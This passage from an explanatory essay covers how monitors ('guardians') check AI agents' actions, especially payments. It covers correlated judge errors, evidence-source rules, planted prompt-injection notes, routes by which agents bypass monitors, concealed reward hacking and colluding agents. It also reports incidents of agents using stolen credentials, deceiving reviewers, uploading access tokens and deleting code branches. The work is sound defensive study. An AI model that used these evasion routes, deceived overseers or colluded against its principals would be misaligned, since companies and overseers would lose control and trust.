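Hall and Thompson's favourable view of prevalence estimates is therefore convincing for common misbehaviour but much less so for rare misbehaviour. There, the company would do better to have people check a random sample of the alarms. If clerks checked 500 of the day's 5,093 alarms and found 10 correct, the company could estimate that about 100 of all the alarms were correct, with a plausible range of 50 to 190. The company could then divide that estimate by the detection rate to account for misses. The result would be far too imprecise to protect any particular payment, but it would reveal a tenfold increase in misbehaviour.

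Estimates also become less certain as the guardian gets weaker. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the variance of the corrected estimate is proportional to 1/(d − f)². If the detection rate fell from 98% to 20% while false positives stayed at 5%, this factor would become about 38 times as large.

A detection rate of 20% is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model judging transaction-handling agents in real use caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. On one set of conversations, it flagged nothing at all. A result of zero can't be corrected for missed defects, because a weak judge may well flag nothing whether defects are rare or common. If a judge this weak did flag one case in ten, the paper estimates that the true share of defective cases would be between 29% and 56%. This range is only an illustration, partly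 because the paper measured detection per defect pattern but the flagged share per turn of conversation. A company whose guardian has flagged nothing for a month should find out the guardian's detection rate before concluding that defects are rare.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had a language model judge 8,600 real coding sessions by a detailed written standard. They looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened a review of their work without permission. They took particular care to avoid false positives among the severe cases, which matters when such cases are rare. If 2% of sessions are truly severe, for example, a false-positive rate of 1% would inflate the count by about half.

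In a public collection of sessions, 1.9% contained a severe weakening of review and 1.8% a severe exaggeration. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. One user accounted for almost half of the severe weakening cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules for the agent to break. A company can't safely use a base rate measured on somebody else's agents, even when they do the same sort of work.

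### Tests on invented misconduct

Before a company deploys an agent, it has no record of the agent's real misconduct. It can still measure false alarms on harmless runs, but to measure misses it has to create examples of misconduct, as METR did for sandbagging. AI developers do the same when they report how reliable their monitors are.

A guardian's measured miss rate can depend largely on which attacks it is tested against. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. With 100 successful attacks a day, the monitor would miss one every five days at the lower rate and 23 every day at the higher rate. A developer that published only the lower figure would give buyers false confidence, even though the measurement was real.

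Claude Code's guardian shows a similar spread across three sets of cases. The first two sets of figures come from gu-log's summary of Anthropic's tests. The last comes from an outside benchmark described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Cases | Number of bad actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% |
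| Actions in deliberately ambiguous situations | 142 | 81% |

The guardian's miss rate was three times as high on real cases as on made-up ones, although the two sets involved different kinds of misconduct. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The outside benchmark placed permitted and forbidden targets close together to test how well the guardian could tell them apart. The guardian flagged 19% of the forbidden actions and 19.8% of the permitted ones, so on this test it did no better than flagging a fifth of all actions at random. Real work is probably easier, since most users don't keep a folder they want deleted next to a nearly identical one they want to keep. But some do, and an average over ordinary traffic would hide how badly the guardian handles those cases.

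Tests of a guardian need difficult genuine invoices as much as tests of the agent do. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditor model for finding something concerning, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. To keep false positives low, they had to include targets that had nothing concerning to find. A company that selects a guardian by its detection rate alone is likely to get one with the same fault.

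### What would make a test set representative

According to AISI, showing that made-up attacks represent the harm agents do in real use is "a difficult, unsolved problem". A company can solve part of it by starting with harmless runs, which it has plenty of. It should draw them at random from its own recent work, with the same tools and mix of suppliers, and have people check whatever the guardian flags.

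Random selection matters because error rates from a convenient set of examples will mislead if the riskiest cases are also the hardest to judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with harmful posts on online platforms, makes this point and recommends drawing the test cases by the same method as the sample used to estimate prevalence. A company can pick more of the high-scoring runs, provided it knows each run's chance of selection and gives more weight to runs that were less likely to be picked.

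The real bad runs used to test a guardian should come from sources other than its own alarms, because its detection rate on runs it had already flagged would be 100%. Supplier complaints, bank statements and yearly audits are better sources. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, though such a log leaves out anything nobody noticed. The log includes one case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code project, and another where an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

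When the company has to invent test cases, it should use several methods that don't share an author or a model, and publish the guardian's miss rate for each. If the rates are close together, the choice of method probably matters little. If they range from 0.2% to 23%, the company should plan for 23% unless it has a good reason to think the attacks that produced that rate are unrealistic.

Testers can also check whether invented transcripts pass for real ones, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did by asking models to pick the more realistic of two. In a similar comparison by Anthropic, a model judged the automated audit more realistic than a real Claude Code session 4.6% of the time. That rose to 32.8% when the auditor had access to real instructions, tool descriptions and code. Even realistic examples cover only the kinds of misconduct the testers thought of.

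Once the guardian is in use, the company could read a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. This is worth doing, but learning much about rare failures takes a lot of reading. In the worked example, only two of the 94,907 unflagged runs are bad. If clerks read 3,000 of them and found no bad runs, the company could conclude that fewer than about 0.1% of the unflagged runs were bad, which still allows for 95 misses a day. With 98 bad runs caught, the guardian's detection rate could be as low as 51%.

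The best evidence for trusting a test set would be that it correctly predicted the guardian's miss rate in deployment. Before deployment, the company would write down the miss rate it expects from its tests. It would then collect real incidents through complaints and audits for several months and calculate the share that the guardian missed. If the two rates agreed across several kinds of misconduct, the company would have good reason to trust its test set until it changed the agent or criminals changed their methods.

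## Whether a guardian judges independently

A company whose guardian misses too many bad payments might add more guardians, but they add less protection if they miss the same payments as the first. Guardians can make the same mistakes as each other or the agent because they run related models, rely on the agent's account of events, or read the same forged document.

### What three guardians are worth

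Suppose three guardians check every payment, each misses 10% of the bad ones, and any of them can block a payment alone. A bad payment gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of that is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that something fools all three guardians in 5% of cases, perhaps a forged invoice that all of them read. Each still misses 10% overall, so on the other 95% of bad payments each must miss a smaller share, q:

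0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053

The chance that all three miss a bad payment is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

Three guardians that each miss 10% of bad payments may share a weakness that makes them all miss the same 5%. About 50 of every 1,000 bad payments then get past all three, instead of the one expected if their misses were independent. A fourth guardian with the same weakness would make almost no difference, because it would miss the same 5%. Testing the guardians one at a time would not reveal the problem, since each misses 10% whether or not they share the weakness. To find it, the company has to record which payments each guardian missed and compare the lists.

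Extra guardians can hold up more good payments even when they add no protection. If three guardians each wrongly flag 5% of good payments, and their errors are independent, together they hold 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of good payments.

Statisticians express the overlap as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of guardians and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the guardians always err together. In the example, r is about 0.47, so the three guardians are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

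Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap in nine models from seven families (related models from one developer). The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%.

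Using models from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Some of the overlap may come from ambiguous items, since people disagreed about many of them too. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

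Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to check product data for online shops. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, making the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Together, they still did better than any single judge. Neither study involved agents or attackers, so the exact figures may not apply to payments. The results are still a good reason to choose a guardian from another developer, and to avoid multiplying miss rates together when estimating how safe several guardians are.

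### When the guardian and the agent share a model

Related models might also be lenient towards each other. This is difficult to measure, because the answers a model prefers from its own family may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges treated the same answers. Four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) each judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts, for 9,312 judgments in total. Models judged text from their relatives but never their own.

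Judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer gave it 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. The effect ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it remained after the researchers took human preferences into account. Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect, since the judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. The same judges also changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

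Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a judge from favoring its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Removing the names eliminated only about 8% of the bias.

Other experiments found no such preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so that writing style could not influence the ratings. Without labels, the models did not favour their own choices. Scores rose when a label attributed a set to the judge and fell when it named another model, whether or not the label was true. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, leading models showed no strong tendency to pass responses from their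 own family. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared a Qwen monitor with a DeepSeek monitor on text from a Qwen model, and the Qwen monitor scored slightly lower in all three comparisons.

The preference seems clearest when models compare pieces of free text and weakest when they answer a specific question about one piece. A payment guardian mostly answers specific questions, and an account number has no style to recognise. Using a guardian from the same model family as the agent is therefore probably less of a problem for checking payments than for grading the agent's written reports.

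A guardian's judgment can depend more on how it receives an action than on which model it runs. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had ten models rate actions such as code changes and e-mails, presenting each action both in a new conversation and as something the model had just done in the current one. In one set of tests, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection if the code was presented as its own work. In a simulation of corporate e-mail, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action.

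The models also became worse at telling good code from bad. In a new conversation, a model had a 99% chance of rating a working code change above a broken one. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own change in the next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in a single response. Letting the model reason more did not reliably help. Telling it who had written the code made almost no difference, whereas Chae and colleagues found that labels had an effect. The tasks were quite different, so both results could be correct.

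A company could easily overlook this bias, because it often disappears when models rate work they didn't produce. In the same coding test, monitors judged another model's code as well when it was formatted as their own earlier turn as when it appeared in a new conversation. A company that tested its guardian on a fixed set of old transcripts might therefore expect 99% and get 89%. At least in the cases that Khullar and colleagues studied, the remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for a verdict there, although continuing the agent's conversation is cheaper.

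### When the guardian takes over the agent's view

A separate conversation doesn't help if the guardian believes whatever it reads in the transcript. METR encountered this problem when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. It used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to help read about 1,300 transcripts, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 in free credits for the model use. It also raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute, according to Hall and Thompson.

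METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent summarised this without stating plainly that it was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the attacking agent knew, the code's owner might have approved it too.

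That reply repeats the attacking agents' justification. The other agents had no authority to approve anything, and a reviewer who started from Hugging Face's side would have seen that at once. METR worries that its report may therefore describe the agents' reasoning too charitably or overstate how impressive their coordination was. It found no sign that the analysis agents lied, but it could not rule out that they misled it deliberately.

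The cause of the leniency is unclear. About a twentieth of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was reviewing some of its own transcripts. But most ran a different OpenAI model, and long passages of confident reasoning might sway any reader. METR did not report a comparison with another company's model, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company. METR got somewhat better results by changing its prompts, but it believes a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

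Agents also give too much weight to what other agents tell them. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 24 tasks, such as choosing the best offer in an online marketplace without falling for a scam. Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. When another model gave them malicious advice, their success rate fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points. Yet the models could generally tell harmful suggestions from useful ones when asked to estimate the value of the suggested action.

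The models could therefore make the necessary judgment but did so only when asked. Robinson and colleagues built software that collects these estimates and uses them to decide whether an agent should follow an adviser. It restored performance under malicious advice to roughly the level without advice and kept most of the benefit of good advice. The study covered few tasks and tested the models as agents, not as guardians, but the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to have a payment guardian judge the payment against the records before it reads the agent's reasons, if it reads them at all. A guardian adds nothing to the check if it simply accepts the agent's statement that the supplier confirmed its new bank account by phone.

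### Twelve monitors and three sources

A guardian from another developer, working in a new conversation and ignoring the agent's explanations, will still approve a fraudulent payment if its only evidence is a forged invoice. The remedy is to give guardians different sources, meaning independent records against which they can check an action. Accountants have long worked this way, comparing an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note. Designers of AI monitors rarely do so. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found only one published design that gave different monitors different evidence.

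Zanolini tested the idea on invented invoices. An agent proposed a payment and attached a short justification. Three sources showed the correct account and amount: the invoice e-mail, the vendor record in the company's accounts and the supplier's web portal. The study paired each of four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) with each source, making twelve monitors. Every monitor received the request, the proposed payment, the justification and its one source, and then approved or rejected the payment.

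After a pilot suggested how the monitors fail, Zanolini set the hypotheses and pass marks before running a larger study on new payments. It produced more than 110,000 verdicts on 6,560 cases, most of them under attack. The two possible errors followed different patterns.

| Error | Where the attack was | Which monitors made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a fraud | In one source, as false details or a false notice | Only those that read that source |
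| Blocking a correct payment | Mainly in the agent's justification, which all twelve read | Models that obey planted instructions, whatever source they read |

In 99.9% of the fraud cases, all the monitors that wrongly approved the payment had read the same source. Text in the justification almost never led a monitor to approve a fraud, but it often led monitors to block correct payments. All 38 notes aimed at particular models made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments. Seventeen of them had this effect on Qwen, nine on Llama, and none on Gemma's three monitors taken together. When Zanolini hid the justification, the notes lost nearly all their effect.

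A model that is hard to fool into approving fraud can still be easy to fool into blocking payments. In the pilot, when a source contained a false notice that the supplier had changed banks, Ministral approved only 1% of frauds, while the other three models approved 33 to 48%. A company that chose Ministral for this resistance would also have got the guardian that was easiest to persuade to block everything.

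A shared source was also the best predictor of which monitors would fail together under attack. A shared model family and shared errors on ordinary payments both predicted almost nothing. Measurements made without an attacker, like Kohli's, may therefore be of little use for predicting which guardians a criminal could fool at the same time.

### Counting sources instead of votes

The company has to combine twelve verdicts on each payment, and one way is to require a minimum number of approvals. A forged source can persuade the four monitors that read it, so the minimum must be at least five. But the most effective blocking notes each turned eight to ten monitors against a correct payment, leaving only two to four that reliably approved it. No minimum would therefore stop the forgery and still reliably let the correct payment through.

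Zanolini's rule executes a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources. Two approvals are enough if one monitor read the invoice and the other read the vendor record, but four are not enough if all the monitors read only the same forged invoice.

The study compared this rule with several ways of counting votes, using attacks that had played no part in choosing the rules' settings.

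| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Weighted vote (more accurate monitors count for more) | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| At least 7 of 12 approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The weighted vote, the best of the counting rules, blocked about eight times as many correct payments as the two-source rule at the same level of safety. The difference was 6.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 9.8. The two-source rule kept its advantage when Zanolini divided the attacks differently. The advantage shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points in four results that used only notes aimed at a model that had played no part in setting the rules, and three of the four fell short of the five-point margin set in advance. These percentages describe payments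 under heavy attack, so a company would normally see far fewer blocked payments under either rule.

An attacker who knows the rule can do more damage. Zanolini let a simulated attacker choose the most harmful attack in the study. The attacker blocked 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and all of them under a simple majority.

The two-source rule is safe only if monitors rarely approve a fraud by chance, because two approvals out of twelve are enough if they come from different sources. The monitors in the study had a carefully adjusted prompt and approved none of 20 frauds that came without an attack. If each of the twelve instead independently missed 10% of frauds, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of a source's four monitors approved a given fraud would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The chance of this happening for two or more sources,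 which would let the fraud through, would be about 27%. With one monitor per source, it would be 2.8%.

A company with error-prone guardians should therefore use few of them per source or require more than one approval outside any single source. The stricter version of Zanolini's rule requires these extra approvals. In the study, it let no frauds through but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

### The attack that no rule could handle

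Zanolini had also predicted that some rule for combining the twelve monitors' verdicts would withstand every attack in the study, neither executing a fraudulent payment nor blocking a correct one. The prediction failed this worst-case test because a single note, aimed at Gemma, made ten of the twelve monitors reject correct payments at least half the time. The two exceptions, one running Qwen and the other Gemma, both read the invoice.

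If those two approve and the other ten object, the payment may be correct, with a note misleading the ten. It may also be a fraud, with a forged invoice misleading the two. The software that applies the rule receives the same verdicts either way, so it can't be right both times. Formally, let M be the set of all monitors, A any set that one attack can fool into approving a fraud, and R any set that one attack can fool into blocking a correct payment. A rule without errors exists only if

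A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and every R

For every such pair of attacks, at least one monitor must resist both. Here A was the four invoice readers and R was the ten monitors that the note had compromised, and together they included all twelve monitors.

Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting this outcome as a negative result, and did so. The practical damage was smaller than the failed test might suggest. The ten monitors rejected many of the payments but not all, so approvals from a second source often remained, and even the most harmful attack blocked only 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule.

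Adding a thirteenth monitor solved the problem for the attacks in the study. This monitor was a rule engine that compared the payment with the vendor record field by field, so notes could not affect its decision. Under the same attack, the two invoice readers and the rule engine approved the payment. The readers counted as one source and the engine as a second, so the payment went through. With the engine included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best counting rule blocked 5.8%.

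The engine can still be wrong if somebody changes the vendor record. An attacker who forges one record and persuades every language model would defeat a group with only one rule engine. To be sure of withstanding b forged records and any amount of persuasion, a company needs 2b + 1 monitors that cannot be persuaded, each with an independent record, so it needs three to withstand one forged record.

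Zanolini accepts the objection that three rule engines could do the whole job without any AI, but only if every source were a table with the same fields. The invoice is an e-mail and the portal is a web page, so even finding the amount requires reading them. Rules also can't judge whether a payment makes sense, and people can't check every payment, so Zanolini recommends using rule engines and models together and sending the doubtful cases to a person.

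### Results for larger models

Zanolini replayed a sample of 340 pilot cases with much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, without fixing the hypotheses in advance. The table shows the share of correct payments that each model blocked because of a note in the justification.

| Model | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% |
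| Qwen 3.5 9B | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% |

Gemma, the smallest model, was the most resistant of the four small ones, while the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than three of them, so size alone does not explain the differences. The three leading models ignored every note in the justification, and Argon obeyed only one note planted in a source. Zanolini also tested two sets of attacks tailored to Opus. One set changed none of 640 verdicts. The other got no frauds approved but made Opus block 11 of 320 correct payments.

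Resistance to persuasion did not protect these models against forged evidence. In the replayed cases, Opus and Astra gave a wrong verdict whenever, and only when, their own source contained false details. Opus, Astra and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on all 1,020 verdicts, including the wrong ones. Using guardians from three companies and showing them all the same e-mail would therefore have given no more protection against a forged e-mail than using one guardian.

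When one strong model read each of the three sources, requiring two approvals produced no errors on the test cases. Requiring all three blocked 31% of correct payments, since one forged source was enough to block a payment. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only model, even the best rule blocked 34.5% of correct payments, because its three monitors tended to be persuaded by the same notes.

Opus refused 30% of 40 correct payments when the invoice e-mail contained a line that looked like a sign of tampering, even though the line contained no instructions. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused none. Such caution is hardly a fault in a guardian, but if every guardian must approve a payment, someone could exploit it to stop payments.

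Suppose a company checks the vendor record with a rule engine, and the invoice and the portal with one model each. An attacker then makes the invoice and the portal look suspicious. If each model independently refuses 30% of correct payments, the two-source rule still lets 1 − 0.3², or 91%, of them through. Requiring all three checks to approve would let through 0.7², or 49%.

### Where the sources run out

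Zanolini's results come from a single made-up task in which three independent records all contain the right answer. Refunds, changes of bank details and requests for access should be similar, because a company can usually check them against records that the requester does not control. Zanolini did not test tasks such as drafting a reply to an angry supplier. The method is less useful there, because no record shows what the reply should say and careful reviewers may disagree.

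Real sources may also be less independent than those in the study. A criminal who breaks into a supplier's systems may be able to change both its invoices and its portal. The vendor record is no more independent if a clerk updates it from an e-mailed form. A company should trace where each record gets its information and count records with the same origin as one source.

Agreement between sources shows only that a payment matches the records. An employee who gets a cousin's firm added to the vendor file and submits a matching invoice has created records that agree with each other. Zanolini excludes such requests from the study and recommends other controls for them, such as approval by two people.

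## What a guardian cannot see

Every monitor in Zanolini's study received the payment it had to judge and a record to check it against. In practice, even a guardian with perfect judgment would miss some bad actions. An agent may bypass the guardian, or its written reasoning may leave out its real purpose. Several agents may also each do a harmless-looking part of something harmful.

### Actions that bypass the guardian

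The accounts-payable agent normally pays through a tool call, which the guardian intercepts. If the agent can also run programs, it could write a script that contacts the bank directly, or set the computer's scheduler to release every waiting draft at midnight. A guardian attached to the payment tool would not intercept either action.

Let c be the share of bad actions that reach the guardian, and d its detection rate for those actions. Then

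overall detection rate = c × d

If a fifth of bad actions bypass the guardian, one with 98% detection catches only 78.4% of all bad actions, and a perfect one catches 80%. A test that sends every action to the guardian measures its detection rate, d, but not the share of bad actions that reach it, c.

*guardscope* presents a framework for measuring coverage. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight designs for the controls that companies place around agents. To find out what a control missed, the framework compares the control's log with a record from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' access to files and the network. An action counts as checked if the control made a decision about it, and as prevented if something else, such as a network block, stopped it. An action that took effect without a decision from the control counts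 as having bypassed it.

| Where the control runs | Paths checked, of 15 | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway for tools reached over the web | 1 | The full content of each request |
| A gateway that all separate tool programs must use, with direct internet access blocked | 3, with a fourth prevented | The full content of each request |
| The software that carries out the agent's tool calls | 5 | The tool, its arguments and the session |
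| The operating system's kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses and the history of each process |

These counts come from analysing the designs, and a few paths depend on how a company sets up its system. Five paths escape every design outside the kernel, including jobs handed to a scheduler and programs that keep running after the call that started them ends. Most of the existing products the study classified use designs with narrow coverage, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level control it found to test.

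The researchers then replayed 15 fixed actions through real controls, without a language model, so that every run was the same. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials. One setup combined a gateway from Microsoft with the agent software's own permission checks. It checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

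ActPlane showed almost the reverse pattern, checking seven of the eight other actions but none of the tool calls. It monitors only certain kernel events, far fewer than its position would allow. Together, the two setups checked 14 of the 15 actions, missing only one network message that ActPlane doesn't cover.

The 15 actions represent only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 are still predictions. The test also does not estimate how often a real agent would bypass a guardian, because the researchers chose the actions to cover different types. It does show that more than half of a fixed set of actions can go unchecked even with a second control.

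### Covering or closing the other routes

*guardscope* recommends combining controls at different layers, such as permission checks in the agent's software and monitoring in the kernel. Combining several controls outside the kernel would not cover the five missing paths, because none of those controls receives them. The evidence for the recommended combination is promising but indirect, since the 14 out of 15 result comes from adding up separate runs.

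Kernel monitoring also has drawbacks. The kernel's record might show that a program opened the vendor file, but not which invoice the agent was working on, and it includes activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. Kernel monitors can also be awkward to install. ActPlane failed to load on two other kernel versions that the researchers tried.

Closing a route is often simpler than monitoring it. The researchers tested this by blocking all internet traffic except through the gateway. Both actions that tried to open a direct connection failed, and the kernel's record confirmed it. AISI likewise tightened its controls on internet access after its July 2026 incident.

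The company could do something similar by making the payment system accept releases only from the software that enforces the guardian's verdicts. The agent could still write a script or schedule a job, but neither would have permission to move money. This works well for payments because the company knows in advance which action it needs to protect. It is harder with a coding agent, whose job involves running programs that nobody has listed.

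### What written reasoning adds

A guardian can see every action an agent takes and still not know its purpose. An agent that downloads the whole vendor file may be looking for a supplier whose name someone misspelt on an invoice, or it may be collecting bank details for an outsider, and the tool call is the same in both cases. The agent's written reasoning may show which it is doing, much as Claude's reasoning showed what the model knew in Anthropic's cybersecurity incident.

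Reasoning can also reveal reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites earlier research in which a monitor detected cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning. But the same research found that when the monitor's verdict was part of the training reward, the model could learn to keep cheating without revealing its intent in its reasoning. Developers therefore have a good reason not to use the monitor as a training signal, though concealment has also appeared after training that penalised only a model's final actions.

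Written reasoning can also omit what caused the behaviour, even when the agent isn't concealing anything. This matters most when the action looks normal. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

A guardian should therefore give more weight to reasoning that looks bad than to reasoning that looks innocent. Suppose 2% of runs are bad, and 0.1% of good runs contain reasoning that looks bad by accident. The table shows how likely a run is to be bad, depending on what share of bad runs contain reasoning that looks bad.

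| | 60% of bad runs reveal their purpose | 20% of bad runs reveal their purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning looks bad | 92% | 80% |
| Reasoning looks innocent | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Reasoning that looks bad is strong evidence of a bad run, even when few bad runs produce it. Innocent-looking reasoning is then almost worthless as evidence, since it lowers the chance of a bad run only from 2% to 1.6%. A payment guardian could reasonably hold a payment because of what the agent wrote, but it should not release one on that basis if the vendor file contradicts the agent.

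### Models are becoming harder to monitor

AISI defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examined how monitorability might change, drawing on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-governmental organisations. It described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless developers and others acted.

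AISI has since tracked the relevant properties in the models it tests before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concluded that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This is stronger evidence than the interviews because it comes from tests of new models.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of how developers build and train models. OpenAI measured how well models reason without writing anything down, which leaves less for a guardian to read. It also measured how far models can control what their written reasoning contains, which could let them make that reasoning less informative.

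Models that predict text better also tended to reason better without writing their reasoning down, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. These are all common ways to make models more capable, so the trend is unlikely to reverse by itself.

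OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, and neither measures how often a guardian misses misbehavior. A model that can solve a problem silently might still write out its plan whenever the task is hard. But OpenAI relies on monitoring to argue that its models are safe, so it had little reason to want this result.

The guardians in Claude Code and Codex would lose little if written reasoning became less informative, because neither reads the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's internal monitors would lose more, as would investigations like METR's, which try to establish why an agent acted as it did.

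For a company, the most practical remedy is to ensure that no important verdict depends on the agent's written reasoning alone. Zanolini's results support this for payments, where independent records exist. For work without such records, a guardian might use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. Such methods don't depend on what the agent writes, but they are not yet mature enough to replace reading its reasoning. AISI's practice of testing monitorability before release is also useful, because it can show that a new model needs tighter permissions than the old one.

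### One compromised agent or two colluding ones

A guardian that judges actions one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them even when agents are colluding, meaning that they covertly coordinate against the interests of the people they work for. Suppose one agent maintains a company's vendor file, another matches invoices to orders, and a third makes payments. If the first adds a sham supplier and the second approves its invoice, the third makes a payment that agrees with every record.

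*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing defences in such settings. Its scenarios cover web browsing, coding, desktop computer use, customer service and the allocation of shared resources, such as hospital appointments. In the most informative comparison, several coding agents repaired different faults in the same software project. Some attacks used a single compromised agent, and others used a colluding pair.

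The table shows the attack success rates for a monitor that judged each action alone and a guardian that also kept a history. For comparison, it also gives the rates for an instruction to behave securely and for a setup in which a separate model summarised tool results to remove anything harmful.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instruction | 64% | 40% |
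| Monitor without a history | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian with a history | 12% | 34% |
| Summarised tool results | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian each cut a compromised agent's success by 60 percentage points, but neither gave measurable protection against collusion. Each collusion figure has a confidence interval about 25 points wide, so either defence may have had a small effect, but a 60-point effect is very unlikely. Keeping a history didn't help, presumably because the guardian still judged one action at a time.

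The single-agent result is encouraging in that the monitor used GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model than the GPT-5.4 agent it was monitoring. However, the attacks followed fixed templates, so the result probably overstates how well the defences work. The monitor also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents usually recovered by trying again, so they completed about as many tasks as before. Raising the monitor's threshold removed the false alarms but allowed 30% of the attacks to succeed.

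The evidence on collusion is narrower than the table might suggest, because the finding depends on the coding tasks. Hagag and colleagues also had agents collude while assigning software tasks to developers, but the colluders gained no measurable advantage even without a defence, so that experiment can't show whether a guardian would have stopped them.

### Looking for collusion inside the models

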